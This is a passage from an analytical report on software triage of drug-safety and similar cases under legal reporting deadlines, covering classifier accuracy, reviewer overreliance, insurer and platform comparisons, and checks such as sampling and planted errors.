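lowest possible recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 0.76 means that recall, the share of true cases the classifier finds, is at least 61%. If that F1 score applies to the "serious" label, the classifier could miss between 0 and 387 of every 1,000 serious cases. Even with an F1 of 0.99, it could miss up to about 20 per 1,000.

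The case-processing system scored highest at identifying the reporter's occupation and lowest, with an F1 of 0.36, at finding the sentence that described the adverse event. That F1 means at least one of precision and recall was 36% or lower. Finding the sentence is part of deciding whether a document contains an event at all. The test may have been strict, since software can miss the exact sentence and still detect that an event occurred. But a company that relied on this step to reject documents could lose cases entirely.

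Newer language models are not always better at narrow tasks. In a pilot by Wu and colleagues, a small model trained on reports beat the general model Llama-4 at extracting safety information from the text of drug reports, with an F1 of 0.54 compared with 0.42. On vaccine reports, the scores were 0.53 and 0.31. Wu and colleagues present the comparison only as an illustration. Llama-4 had no training for the task and is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results are little evidence of how well those models would perform.

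### Claims of time saved

The Porto Pharmacovigilance Centre in Portugal uses a Bayesian network to assess whether drugs caused the reactions reported to it. The network calculates the probability that the drug was responsible from facts about the case, using links that experts have specified. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance: a narrative review and practical experience* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool cut processing times from days to hours and that its results agreed closely with expert judgment.

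A fall from days to hours presumably refers to the total time a case takes, and the case may have spent most of that time waiting for an expert. The time the expert spends working on it could have fallen much less, or not at all. A shorter wait helps meet a reporting deadline, but it doesn't show whether people examine each result as carefully as they examined cases before.

The same review cites a model for hospital reports that reduced manual review by 64% and improved the detection of allergic reactions by 24%. These figures are more informative because a tool can reduce manual review simply by hiding cases, and the improved detection is evidence that this one did not.

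Vendors' claims call for more caution because a vendor can choose which customers and months to count. A company can test a claim by having the same staff work with and without the tool. CIOMS cites one such crossover study, in which a drug company's safety department tried a ChatGPT-based tool for drafting follow-up letters. Letters are easier to study than triage because the person who requests a draft reads it before sending it.

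### The FDA's tools and the people who use them

The FDA has tried AI mainly to assess reports it has already received, after the company has met or missed its deadline. One early model was used to find possible anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in reports about the 2009 swine flu vaccine. It reached an F1 of 0.758 against human experts, according to Ball and Dal Pan. Another identified reports with enough information to judge causality, with scores above 0.80. By 2022 the agency routinely used software to extract details such as a patient's age from the text, and it was still integrating a tool that finds duplicates.

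*Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes trials in which FDA safety reviewers welcomed the duplicate finder but resisted software that estimated whether a drug had caused an event. Accuracy did not determine which tools they accepted. The duplicate finder compared the same details that reviewers already compared by hand and showed them which ones matched. One reviewer said, "Really a big help to save time." Another said it found cases the manual process would have missed, but that people still had to screen the results.

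The effort needed to check the software's output explains much of the difference. A reviewer can compare two reports and quickly see whether they describe the same patient. To check a causality estimate, she has to weigh the timing, the patient's other medicines and other possible causes, which is most of the work of making the estimate herself. Ball and colleagues conclude that in this setting, causality software must be either perfect or checked so thoroughly that much of its benefit is lost.

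Seriousness probably falls between the two. A reviewer can confirm a hospital admission from one sentence, but a convulsion treated at home takes medical judgment and more time. Software that shows the evidence for its label makes the first kind of check faster. An earlier model by Routray and colleagues, mentioned by Bergman and colleagues, identifies the terms that support its seriousness label. But a "non-serious" label usually rests on the absence of such terms, so the reviewer still has to read the rest of the report to confirm it.

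Many simpler steps were still manual in 2024. One example from Ball and colleagues is checking whether an event appears on the drug's label. The liver case got its 15-day deadline through this check.

### The case for a human in the loop, in 2022 and 2026

In 2022, Ball and Dal Pan argued that a company could do without human review only if its software's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, approached 1.0, and that none of the published systems came close. They also suggested two informal tests for full automation. Experts should see no obvious pattern in the software's mistakes, and the mistakes should resemble ordinary differences of opinion between experts.

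For software that still needed a reviewer, they proposed that the person and the software together should do at least as well as people had done alone. This is a demanding standard because a company has to measure the final decisions, including those where a reviewer wrongly accepted the software's answer, rather than just test the software. They also wanted a formal validation each time someone retrained the model.

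An argument based on accuracy weakens as software improves, and language models have improved a great deal since 2022. In 2026, Wu and colleagues, including Ball, reached a similar conclusion by arguing that the limit lies in the task. They call a task computable if people can define its inputs and outputs, specify its steps precisely enough to trace them, and judge the result by reliable criteria. Checking that a case has its four required elements meets this standard, but judging causality mostly doesn't, because experts can't fully explain how they do it.

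On this view, some steps should be checked more than others. Wu and colleagues expect software to take over more of the routine work while people concentrate on difficult judgments and supervision. They recommend introducing the software in stages and defining when a person must step in, though they acknowledge that this boundary may move as models improve. But they argue that an assessment must persuade a human expert who can be held accountable for it, and better accuracy alone would not meet that condition.

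The weakness of this approach is that a computable step can still go wrong. Even a program that applied the validity rule perfectly would have rejected the Novo Nordisk death report that lacked a patient identifier in the database. How closely people check a step should therefore depend on the consequences of a mistake as well as on how well software can perform the step.

Wu and colleagues also recommend broader testing than the 2022 paper does. Besides measuring a model's accuracy and having experts examine its output, they want studies of how that output affects reviewers' decisions in real work. They note that explanations of an AI's reasoning can make reviewing take more mental effort, which fits the experiment in which AI-written explanations stopped helping people under a time limit.

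### The Adverse Event Monitoring System

On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports about all the products it regulates. According to the FDA's launch announcement, the agency had been processing about six million reports a year in seven databases. AEMS included drug and vaccine reports at launch, and the agency planned to add device reports, previously in MAUDE, by the end of May. The public can now see reports as they arrive instead of every quarter.

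*Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the launch of the new platform did not change what companies must submit. The 15-day and 30-day deadlines therefore still apply, and the platform does not ease the burden on the people who review cases before a company sends them.

The FDA's page on the system mentions AI for two tasks, redacting personal details before publication and digitizing documents such as scanned forms so their data can be used. The page also mentions "advanced case processing workflows" but doesn't specify whether AI decides which reports staff read first, how accurate the tools are, or who checks them. Digitization can affect sorting even if no AI ranks the reports. If the software misses a ticked box for hospital admission on a faxed form, a serious report may look non-serious to the next person who sees it.

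A contractor, the software company ThinkTrends, has made broader claims. BriefGlance's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Overhaul National Safety Monitoring System* (2026), which appears to repeat the company's publicity, states that its AI takes in the reports, classifies them and extracts the important information, while FDA staff make the final decisions. "Classifies" could mean judging medical urgency or just distinguishing a fax from an emailed form. The article cites a 3,000% increase in user activity during a pilot, which does not measure how well the AI sorted reports. It gives no error rate and does not describe how staff check the results.

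The FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years, or $24 million a year. The old databases cost $37 million a year to run, so most of the savings could come from operating fewer databases, and they are also not evidence of faster review.

### Device complaints

None of the systems on the CIOMS list sorts complaints about medical devices. The report cites a 2011 tool for searching device reports, but searching for similar reports is a different task from deciding whether a complaint must go to the regulator.

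A model's accuracy on drug reports would be a poor guide to that decision. A drug case is serious because of what happened to the patient, which the report often states. A US device maker must also report some malfunctions that harmed nobody. If an infusion pump stops while a nurse is testing it, the complaint may mention no patient, no injury and no alarming medical term. The software would have to account for what the pump does and what would happen if it stopped during treatment. A current language model may be able to do this, but a test on drug reports would not show how reliably.

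Becton Dickinson said its late reports on device complaints came from old service records that it had reviewed again. Software could make such a review much faster, and might at first produce many late reports. A company that starts using AI to find missed complaints may therefore look worse for a while because it is finding more of them.

### Overrides, minutes and days left

Published accuracy figures describe only the software. To judge the human review, readers also need to know how often reviewers overrule the software, how long they spend on each case, and whether either changes as the due date approaches, but such figures are rare.

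An override rate would be easy for a company to calculate, but it means little by itself. Suppose the software is wrong in a share e of cases, reviewers correct a share r of those mistakes, and they wrongly overrule a share f of its correct labels. Then

override rate = e × r + (1 − e) × f

In the Swedish example, about 16% of the labels in the slow pile are wrong. If reviewers overruled 4% of the labels there, they would catch at most a quarter of the mistakes. A reviewer who performed like the first Swedish assessor would overrule about 30%, and more than half of those changes would be wrong. A low override rate is therefore reassuring only if the company knows that the software rarely makes mistakes.

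The link with the deadline would be harder to interpret because, as with drug applications, the cases still unfinished near the deadline are probably the more difficult ones. Software probably makes more mistakes on difficult cases, so reviewers who checked every case equally well would be expected to override more labels in the last days. If reviewers instead overrode fewer labels and spent fewer minutes per case, that would suggest they were accepting labels to finish the reports on time.

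Companies may already have some of these figures. CIOMS notes that the European Medicines Agency holds them responsible for validating their models and for monitoring and documenting the models' performance. But a company can monitor a model's accuracy without recording what its reviewers do with the output. Since June 2024, the FDA has run a program in which companies discuss AI for drug safety with the agency, partly to spread knowledge about such tools. It would be useful for the program to request override rates by the number of days left before the deadline, since most safety databases already need to store the due date and the time of each decision.

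## AI sorting under legal deadlines in other fields

Health insurers, online platforms and banks also use software to sort cases that they must decide or report by a legal deadline. Lawsuits and official inquiries have made some of their figures public, including a few kinds that drug companies rarely publish, such as how long a doctor allegedly spent on a case before approving the software's proposal.

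### Health insurers' coverage decisions

Many US insurers require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Medicare Advantage plans, private insurers' alternative to the government's health insurance for older people, had 14 days to answer a standard request until the end of 2025 and now have seven. Urgent requests have a 72-hour limit. Federal rules give employers' health plans 30 days to decide a claim submitted after treatment, with one possible extension of 15 days.

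The shortest review time in any of these fields is alleged in a lawsuit over claims of this last kind. Cigna, a large insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and pick out claims that did not meet its coverage policy. A medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, then had to sign off on each refusal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each and never opening the patients' files. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) also reports the allegation that one doctor rejected 60,000 claims in a month.

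At the alleged average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, or about 14 working days for one doctor. If the single doctor worked 160 hours that month and did nothing else, she had at most 9.6 seconds per claim. That is eight times the alleged average but still too short to read a medical record.

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but do not offer another. They describe PxDx as a way to pay for covered services faster. They say the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could refuse to pay if they agreed that the service was unnecessary. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admits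 using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

No court has decided who is right about the review times. The court had to treat the allegations as true for most of its ruling. It made one finding based on evidence, that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. It dismissed the main claim for unpaid benefits but let the argument that Cigna broke a promise of review by a doctor go forward. Under the schedule in Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides will argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

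Even if the allegations are true, the 30-day limit probably did not cause such short reviews. At 10 minutes per claim, reviewing 300,000 claims would take 50,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 170 doctors. Cigna would have needed just as many doctors with a 60-day limit, because claims would have kept arriving at the same rate. The time per claim depended on how many doctors the company assigned.

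### Refusals that insurers reversed

Official figures exist for Medicare Advantage, but they cover outcomes, not review times. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), published in June 2026 by the inspector general of the US health department, concerns requests to enter a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in nursing homes, summarizes the results for 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed.

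Out of 1,000 requests, then, insurers refused 120. Patients or doctors appealed about 22 of these refusals and won about 21. Nobody challenged the other 98, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 17%, if all 98 were correct, to nearly 100%, if all 98 were wrong. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, which would put the share below the 95% success rate on appeal. An insurer may also reverse a refusal because the doctor sent better records the second time. The patient needed the care in either case, but only a reversal based on the original records shows that the first reviewer made a mistake.

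The connection with AI is weaker. Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a company that has the same owner as the insurer UnitedHealthcare and is known for software that predicts how much care a patient will need. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that naviHealth refused 14% of requests, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals on appeal. If patients appealed equally often everywhere, these figures imply that insurers also reversed about 92% of the refusals that did not involve naviHealth. The cause of the unreliable first decisions was therefore not specific to one company's software.

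Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

In July, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare, which had reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals. They cited an earlier inquiry, which found that refusals had risen while insurers were investing in predictive software, and that employees "may have been pressured" to follow the software's recommendations. The insurers insisted that a person made every final refusal, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that naviHealth's prediction tool did not decide who could enter a facility. The senators asked the company how it prevents software from unduly influencing its clinicians.

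Insurers object that the figures are old. The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which represents Medicare Advantage plans, said that plans have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. That addresses the complaint about volume but doesn't show whether the remaining refusals are more accurate.

UnitedHealthcare's own tests show how hard it is to interpret a change in refusals. According to the minutes of an April 2021 meeting, a tool that pointed reviewers to the relevant evidence saved six to ten minutes per request. With another model, reviewers worked faster and refused more requests. The company attributed the extra refusals to evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. That is possible, but reviewers would also have worked faster and refused more requests if they had simply followed the model's suggestions.

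Financial savings explain insurers' refusals at least as well as time pressure does. In an October 2022 presentation, the insurer CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It estimated that 225,000 refusals would save $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. Savings of that size give an insurer a reason to refuse doubtful requests even when its reviewers have plenty of time.

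The change in the deadline from 14 days to seven in January 2026 could help separate the two. If reviewers under time pressure refuse more requests, or refuse them less accurately, repeating the June 2024 count might show it, although the insurers' cuts to prior authorization have also changed the mix of requests.

### Removing online content

The US Take It Down Act gives online platforms 48 hours after a valid request from the person shown in an intimate image to remove the image and its copies. Enforcement began on May 19, 2026, and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation. Software is well suited to finding copies but less useful for judging requests, because an image seldom shows whether the person consented to its publication. The Act doesn't require a human decision on each request, and it protects platforms that remove lawful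 material in good faith.

Failures to remove images are also easier to detect than wrongful removals. The law firm Reed Smith points out that one complaint is enough to prove a violation if it shows a valid request and an image that is still online. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, has opened a website where people can report a platform that ignored a valid request or has no process for making one (FTC, 2026). Neither category covers a lawful image that a platform took down by mistake, so the complaints will reveal little about wrongful removals.

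From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large platforms to delete "obviously unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint (Heldt, 2019, *Reading between the lines and the numbers*). Fines could reach €50 million. Critics predicted that moderators with a day to decide would delete anything doubtful. EU rules replaced most of the law in 2024.

The platforms' own reports did not support the simplest version of that prediction. According to the German research institute HIIG, platforms rejected a large majority of complaints in the first months, and Twitter judged that only about 11% required action. Most removals happened within 24 hours. The Counter Extremism Project likewise found that Google and Twitter rejected almost four fifths of complaints. However, many complaints are about obviously lawful content, and a platform can reject all of those and still delete too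 many borderline posts.

A study of deleted comments appears to suggest the opposite. For The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), researchers collected comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Their summary in Tech Policy Press, *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden*, reports that 87.5% to 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the country and platform, with the highest figure in Germany.

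These percentages are weak evidence about the deadline because platforms forbid much that the law allows, such as spam, and the owner of a page can delete comments for any reason. The share of all comments deleted is a better comparison. Reason's *E.U. Censorship Laws Mostly Suppress Legal Speech* reports that it was 4.53% in Germany, 3.18% in France and 0.83% in Sweden. France had no general 24-hour rule, because its constitutional court struck one down in 2020, yet its rate was 70% of Germany's. Something other than the deadline must account for most of the deletions. In the study, the claim that platforms deleted more to avoid fines is only speculation (Reason, 2024).

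The complaint figures and the deletion figures can both be right. The Counter Extremism Project notes that companies could avoid the risk of severe liability by removing content under their own standards instead of the German law. The companies would not count such removals among the complaints they upheld.

*Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany* comes closest to checking the decisions themselves. The researchers compared a medium-sized platform's moderation decisions with their own reading of the law and concluded that the platform had both removed legal content and left illegal content up. Ordinary misunderstanding of the law would explain both kinds of error, but a deadline that pushed moderators only towards removal would not explain why illegal content stayed up.

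India's rules are far stricter. In February 2026 the government cut the deadline for removing unlawful content after notice from 36 hours to three, and set a two-hour limit for intimate images, according to Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment*. The rules also expand platforms' duty to detect such content themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

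With limits this short, ordinary queues cause missed deadlines. Suppose a platform staffed the illustrative reviewer's desk around the clock, with the same 10-minute reviews and 90% utilization. In the queueing model used earlier, the chance that a case waits longer than t minutes is

P(wait > t) = ρ × exp(−(1 − ρ) × t / S)

where ρ is utilization and S is the average review time. About 15% of cases would wait more than three hours before anyone opened them, and 27% would wait more than two. A larger team would have shorter waits at the same utilization, but it would still need spare staff at all hours. For a drug company with 15 days, the same load causes no missed deadlines at all. A platform in India therefore has a strong reason to let software remove content without waiting for a person, even when the number of complaints is manageable.

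### Banks' reports of suspicious activity

Banks have the reporting duty most like a drug company's. Under US law, a bank must report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, within 30 calendar days of detecting facts that may justify a report, or up to 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. Monitoring software flags unusual transactions, and an investigator closes each alert or files a report. The 30 days start once the bank has reason to suspect the activity, not when the software flags it. A bank can therefore leave an alert unopened in a queue without missing the deadline, much as a drug-trial sponsor can with a case it has not yet decided qualifies.

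The number of suspicious activity reports keeps rising. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts 4.1 million from all types of institution in 2025, 8% more than in 2024. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives 4.7 million for fiscal year 2024, which is more than the reported record for 2025. The two counts probably include different things. Thomson Reuters says that continuing and amended reports add about 20% to the official count, and adding 20% to the 3.8 million that Forvis Mazars' figures imply for 2024 gives nearly 4.6 million.

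A rising number of reports could reflect more fraud, better software or unnecessary reports. Banks and investigators call the unnecessary ones defensive filing, because banks report doubtful transactions to protect themselves. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* attributes this mainly to fear of criticism from bank examiners. It quotes a tax investigator whose colleagues have to sort through thousands of reports a month: "If everything is important, then nothing is important." The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the article blames the 30-day limit.

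Statistics on how useful the reports are do not show how many are unnecessary. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting law, says that only 11.7% of the tax agency's criminal investigations started with a suspicious-activity report. The ABA Banking Journal cites a FinCEN figure that more than 87% of the investigations the same agency recommended for prosecution had a related filing, a category that also includes routine reports of large cash transactions. Both figures are percentages of investigations rather than of reports, so a small fraction of the several million reports could produce either one, and the rest could be valuable or worthless.

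The figures also leave out the alerts that investigators closed. If a hurried investigator wrongly closes an alert, the bank files nothing and the case never enters the official count. The same happens when someone wrongly marks a safety case "invalid". The public evidence is therefore almost bound to concern excessive reporting. In late 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance meant to reduce the burden of filing, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN And Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs On Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025).

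### Which way the errors lean

The evidence only partly supports the seemingly natural expectation that a deadline to remove or report something leads people to do too much of it, while a deadline to approve or refuse something leads them to accept whatever the software proposes.

| Field | Time limit | Who decides after the software | Evidence on errors | Better supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
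| Online content, Germany until 2024 | 24 hours if obviously unlawful | Moderators, with no rule that a person decide each case | Most complaints rejected; one platform erred in both directions | Platforms' own rules |
| Suspicious activity, US | 30 days | Bank investigators | Complaints of excessive reporting; no count of wrongly closed alerts | Fear of examiners |
| Nursing-facility admission, US | 14 days in 2024, now 7 | Insurers' clinicians, at least for refusals | 95% of appealed refusals reversed | Savings from refusals |
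| Cigna's PxDx claims | 30 days | Medical directors | Alleged 1.2-second reviews, which Cigna disputes | Staffing and cost |

If the allegations are true, Cigna's case is the clearest example of people accepting whatever software proposes. But PxDx sent the doctors only proposed refusals, so it is unclear whether they would have approved proposed payments just as readily, and therefore whether they were following the software or the company's interest in refusing. None of the evidence from these fields compares decisions made early in the legal period with those made near its end, so none of it isolates the effect of the deadline.

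A simple model explains why the errors might lean differently. Suppose a moderator believes that a removal request is valid with probability p. Leaving up an image that should go has an expected cost L for the platform, and removing a lawful one costs C. The platform does better to remove the image if

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the platform has a 10% chance of paying the $53,088 penalty for an image it wrongly leaves up, so L is about $5,300, and a wrongful removal costs it $50 in complaints and lost users. It should remove any image with more than about a 1% chance of being covered. With time to investigate, the moderator might bring p close to 0 or 1 and usually decide correctly. Without that time, p stays somewhere in between for most requests, and the platform removes nearly all of those images. In this model, the penalties push errors toward wrongful removal, and the deadline affects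 how many errors there are.

For a drug or device company, C is the work an unnecessary report takes, usually a few minutes, and L is the expected loss from missing a case that should have gone to the regulator. When a reviewer is looking at a possibly serious case, C is small and the law is clear, so she should lean towards reporting, as banks do. European device makers seem to do the same, and some admit to over-reporting.

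The balance changes when the software has marked a case "non-serious" or "invalid". If the label is wrong, an inspector may never find the mistake, so L is small for the company however much the patient loses. Approving the label is also quicker than changing it. The company has a legal duty to report, as a bank does, but the reviewer's task at this step is more like that of Cigna's medical directors, who could sign off on a refusal the software had prepared.

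Safety reporting also lacks the appeals that exposed the insurers' mistakes. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals in the inspector general's data, and all the reversals came from those appeals.

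## Ways to protect the check, and how well each has been tested

Patients rarely learn that someone marked their case "non-serious", so they can rarely challenge a wrong label. The company has to stop its reviewers from approving wrong labels, or find the mistakes itself. The table lists the main ways to do this, ordered roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest. Researchers have tested only the first two on people working under different time limits.

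| Measure | Evidence | Result under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers answer before they see the software's label | Experiments with online volunteers | People accepted less wrong advice but took longer |
| The software shows its reasoning | Experiments with volunteers | Decisions improved, but hurrying still did harm |
| Second readers | An experiment with students | Not tested |
| Planted errors | Use in a breast-screening clinic, to measure misses | Not tested |
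| Rechecking a random sample | Statistical theory | Not tested |
| Assigning work by reviewers' capacity | Queueing models and simulations | Simulated only |
| Internal deadlines, extra staff, lists of old cases | Queueing arithmetic and inspection records | Not tested |
| A longer legal deadline | Queueing arithmetic | Not tested |

### Answering before seeing the label

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think at the moment they decide, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such functions on 199 online participants, without time pressure. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

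In the ordinary designs, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. In the forcing designs, they gave their own answer first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The table shows how they did on the first choice when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
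| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |

The drop from 64% to 48% is a fairly small effect, about 0.36 standard deviations. Wrong suggestions lowered participants' accuracy by 41 percentage points in the ordinary designs, and forcing reduced that loss by 19 points. On the full decision, which included the replacement, people followed the AI's wrong suggestion 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

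None of the three forcing designs did significantly better than the others, so this experiment is not evidence that answering first is the best of them. The support for answering first under time pressure comes from Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, in which people with a timer accepted bad advice less often when they answered first, but took about a third longer.

Forcing did not improve accuracy across all the meals combined. Participants did better when the AI was wrong, so they probably did slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right, though the margin of error is wide. If the fall is real, forcing becomes less worthwhile as software improves. With an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, forcing would add about one percentage point to overall accuracy in the cases the AI gets wrong and subtract nearly five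 in the cases it gets right. A drug company might still accept that loss for cases the software would put on the slow track, where a missed error does the most harm.

A reviewer in a surge would not have the extra time for every case. Adding a third to a seven-minute review makes it more than nine minutes, and 60 such reviews would take over nine hours. Even a 30-second wait on each case would take half an hour of her day if she could do nothing else meanwhile. Hiding only the seriousness label until she has read the case and entered her own would take less time. She has to read the case anyway, so the added work is mostly one more click and some thought when the two labels differ.

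Companies that ask reviewers which design they like may choose a less effective one. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the simpler first choice.

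### Showing the software's reasoning

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether explanations protect people who have to hurry. Participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. They made better decisions when the system showed more of its reasoning and worse ones when they had less time, but the added information did not reduce the harm from time pressure. A company should therefore not expect explanations to make up for a shorter review, even if they are worth having at any speed.

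Explanations did better here than in the hotel-review experiment, where they stopped helping under a time limit. But the AI's verdicts in that experiment were no better than chance, so both results may be right.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) points out that showing people more of the software's reasoning can also make them agree with it more. Accuracy can then rise while reviewers catch fewer mistakes. Suppose the software labels 90 of 100 cases correctly, and a reviewer accepts 80 of those labels and rejects six of the ten wrong ones, so she gets 86 cases right. If explanations lead her to accept 88 of the correct labels and reject only five of the wrong ones, she gets 93 right but misses one more of the software's errors. A company that tests explanations should therefore count decisions on correct labels separately from decisions on wrong ones.

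The same study found that telling people how confident the automation was did not make their decisions more accurate. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant difference when their AI displayed its confidence. Letting people choose how much explanation they see does not seem to help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that decisions were no more accurate with this choice than with a fixed setting.

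### Rechecking a sample

A company without time to review every case in full can do so for the high-risk ones and a random sample of the rest. "High-risk" should depend partly on facts other than the software's label, such as a death, a newly approved drug or the word "hospital" in the call notes. Otherwise a serious case that the software has mislabelled gets the lighter review. It would also be sensible to review every case that the software marks for rejection as invalid, since no later report will lead anyone to reconsider it.

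The sample shows how often the software is wrong about the remaining cases. Suppose the company wants to know whether at least 1% of its "non-serious" labels are wrong. If exactly 1% are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no error is 0.99ⁿ. The company needs this chance to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

If a second review of 299 cases finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If it finds one error, the company needs to review about 473 cases in total, with no further errors, to reach the same conclusion. When no errors are found, the number of cases needed is about 3 divided by the error rate to be ruled out, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% would require about 3,000 cases.

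Reviewers would detect poor software much sooner. In the example based on the Swedish model, about one in six cases on the slow track was serious, so a sample of 17 would have a 95% chance of including at least one serious case.

The calculation assumes that the person who rechecks a case always recognizes an error. If she recognizes only 77% of serious cases, as one of the Swedish assessors did, the company needs about 386 cases instead of 299. The calculation also assumes a steady error rate. A surge in cases caused by a new kind of injury could raise the rate halfway through, and a sample that mixes quiet and busy weeks would hide the change.

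At ten minutes each, 299 rechecks take about 50 hours. The illustrative reviewer has 40 spare minutes on an ordinary day and needs some of them to absorb random variation. If she rechecks two cases a day, the sample takes 150 working days, or about seven months. Ten reviewers could finish it in three weeks. But if the true error rate is 1%, she would find only about three of the roughly 46 serious cases that the software put on the slow track in those seven months. The company should draw the sample within days of receiving the cases, so that it can still send a 15-day report on time for any serious case the sample reveals.

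### Planted errors and second readers

A random sample tests the software. To test whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes, the company can plant cases with labels it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers correct. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The breast-screening study that added 50 known cancers to a clinic's normal work is evidence that clinics can do this without the readers noticing much difference in their workload.

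If reviewers correct 40 of 50 planted errors, their true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The company would need many more planted errors, about 290 in each period, to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% in quiet weeks to 70% in busy ones. If each member of a team of 20 reviewed one a day, the team would finish 290 in about three weeks. Each reviewer would spend 10 minutes of a seven-hour day on this, or 2.4% of their time.

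Planted errors could even make reviewers more careful, since people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. Nobody appears to have tested this on safety reviewers. If it works, the test will overstate how well they review without it. The company also has to remove every planted case before it reaches the regulator, and could miss one in a busy week.

A second reader adds work and may catch fewer additional errors than expected. Under the illustrative curve from the queueing section, one ten-minute review misses 22% of the software's errors. Splitting those ten minutes equally between two readers would barely help, since they would still miss 19% to 22%, depending on whether they tend to miss the same errors. Two full reviews would miss only 5% to 12%, but they would double the workload, which a team in a surge does not have time for. Second readers make more sense for a small group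 of decisions, such as rejections, than for every case. The two readers should also work without seeing each other's answers, because a second reader who sees an approved label has the same reason to agree with it as the first reader had to agree with the software.

### Dividing the work

Teams that divide cases equally can still overload individual reviewers. Suppose nine cases in ten take 5 minutes and one in ten takes 55. A reviewer who receives exactly 38 cases a day averages 380 minutes of work, but on about one day in three she has more than the 420 minutes available. Teams can prevent this by assigning cases by expected length and stopping when a reviewer's day is full. Software could estimate the length from the number of documents and the type of event.

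A manager can send the leftover cases to a colleague with spare time, let them wait, or leave them to the software, as in the models where the choice depends on how full the reviewers' queue is. Evidence for such assignment rules comes from mathematics and simulated reviewers. However people behave, the rules have the advantage of creating a record of the cases that nobody had time to check, whereas a reviewer who hurries through 60 cases leaves 60 approvals that look the same.

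Extra staff help even if they arrive late. After the 30-day surge, one reviewer working alone needs another 135 working days to clear the backlog. If an equally fast colleague joins her on the day the calls return to normal, they clear it in 12 working days. The longest wait would then be about nine working days, so no report would be late if the reviewers had the whole legal period for their step. But a new employee could not work that fast and would take up some of the first reviewer's time, so the company would have to train people from other departments in advance.

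### Internal deadlines and incomplete reports

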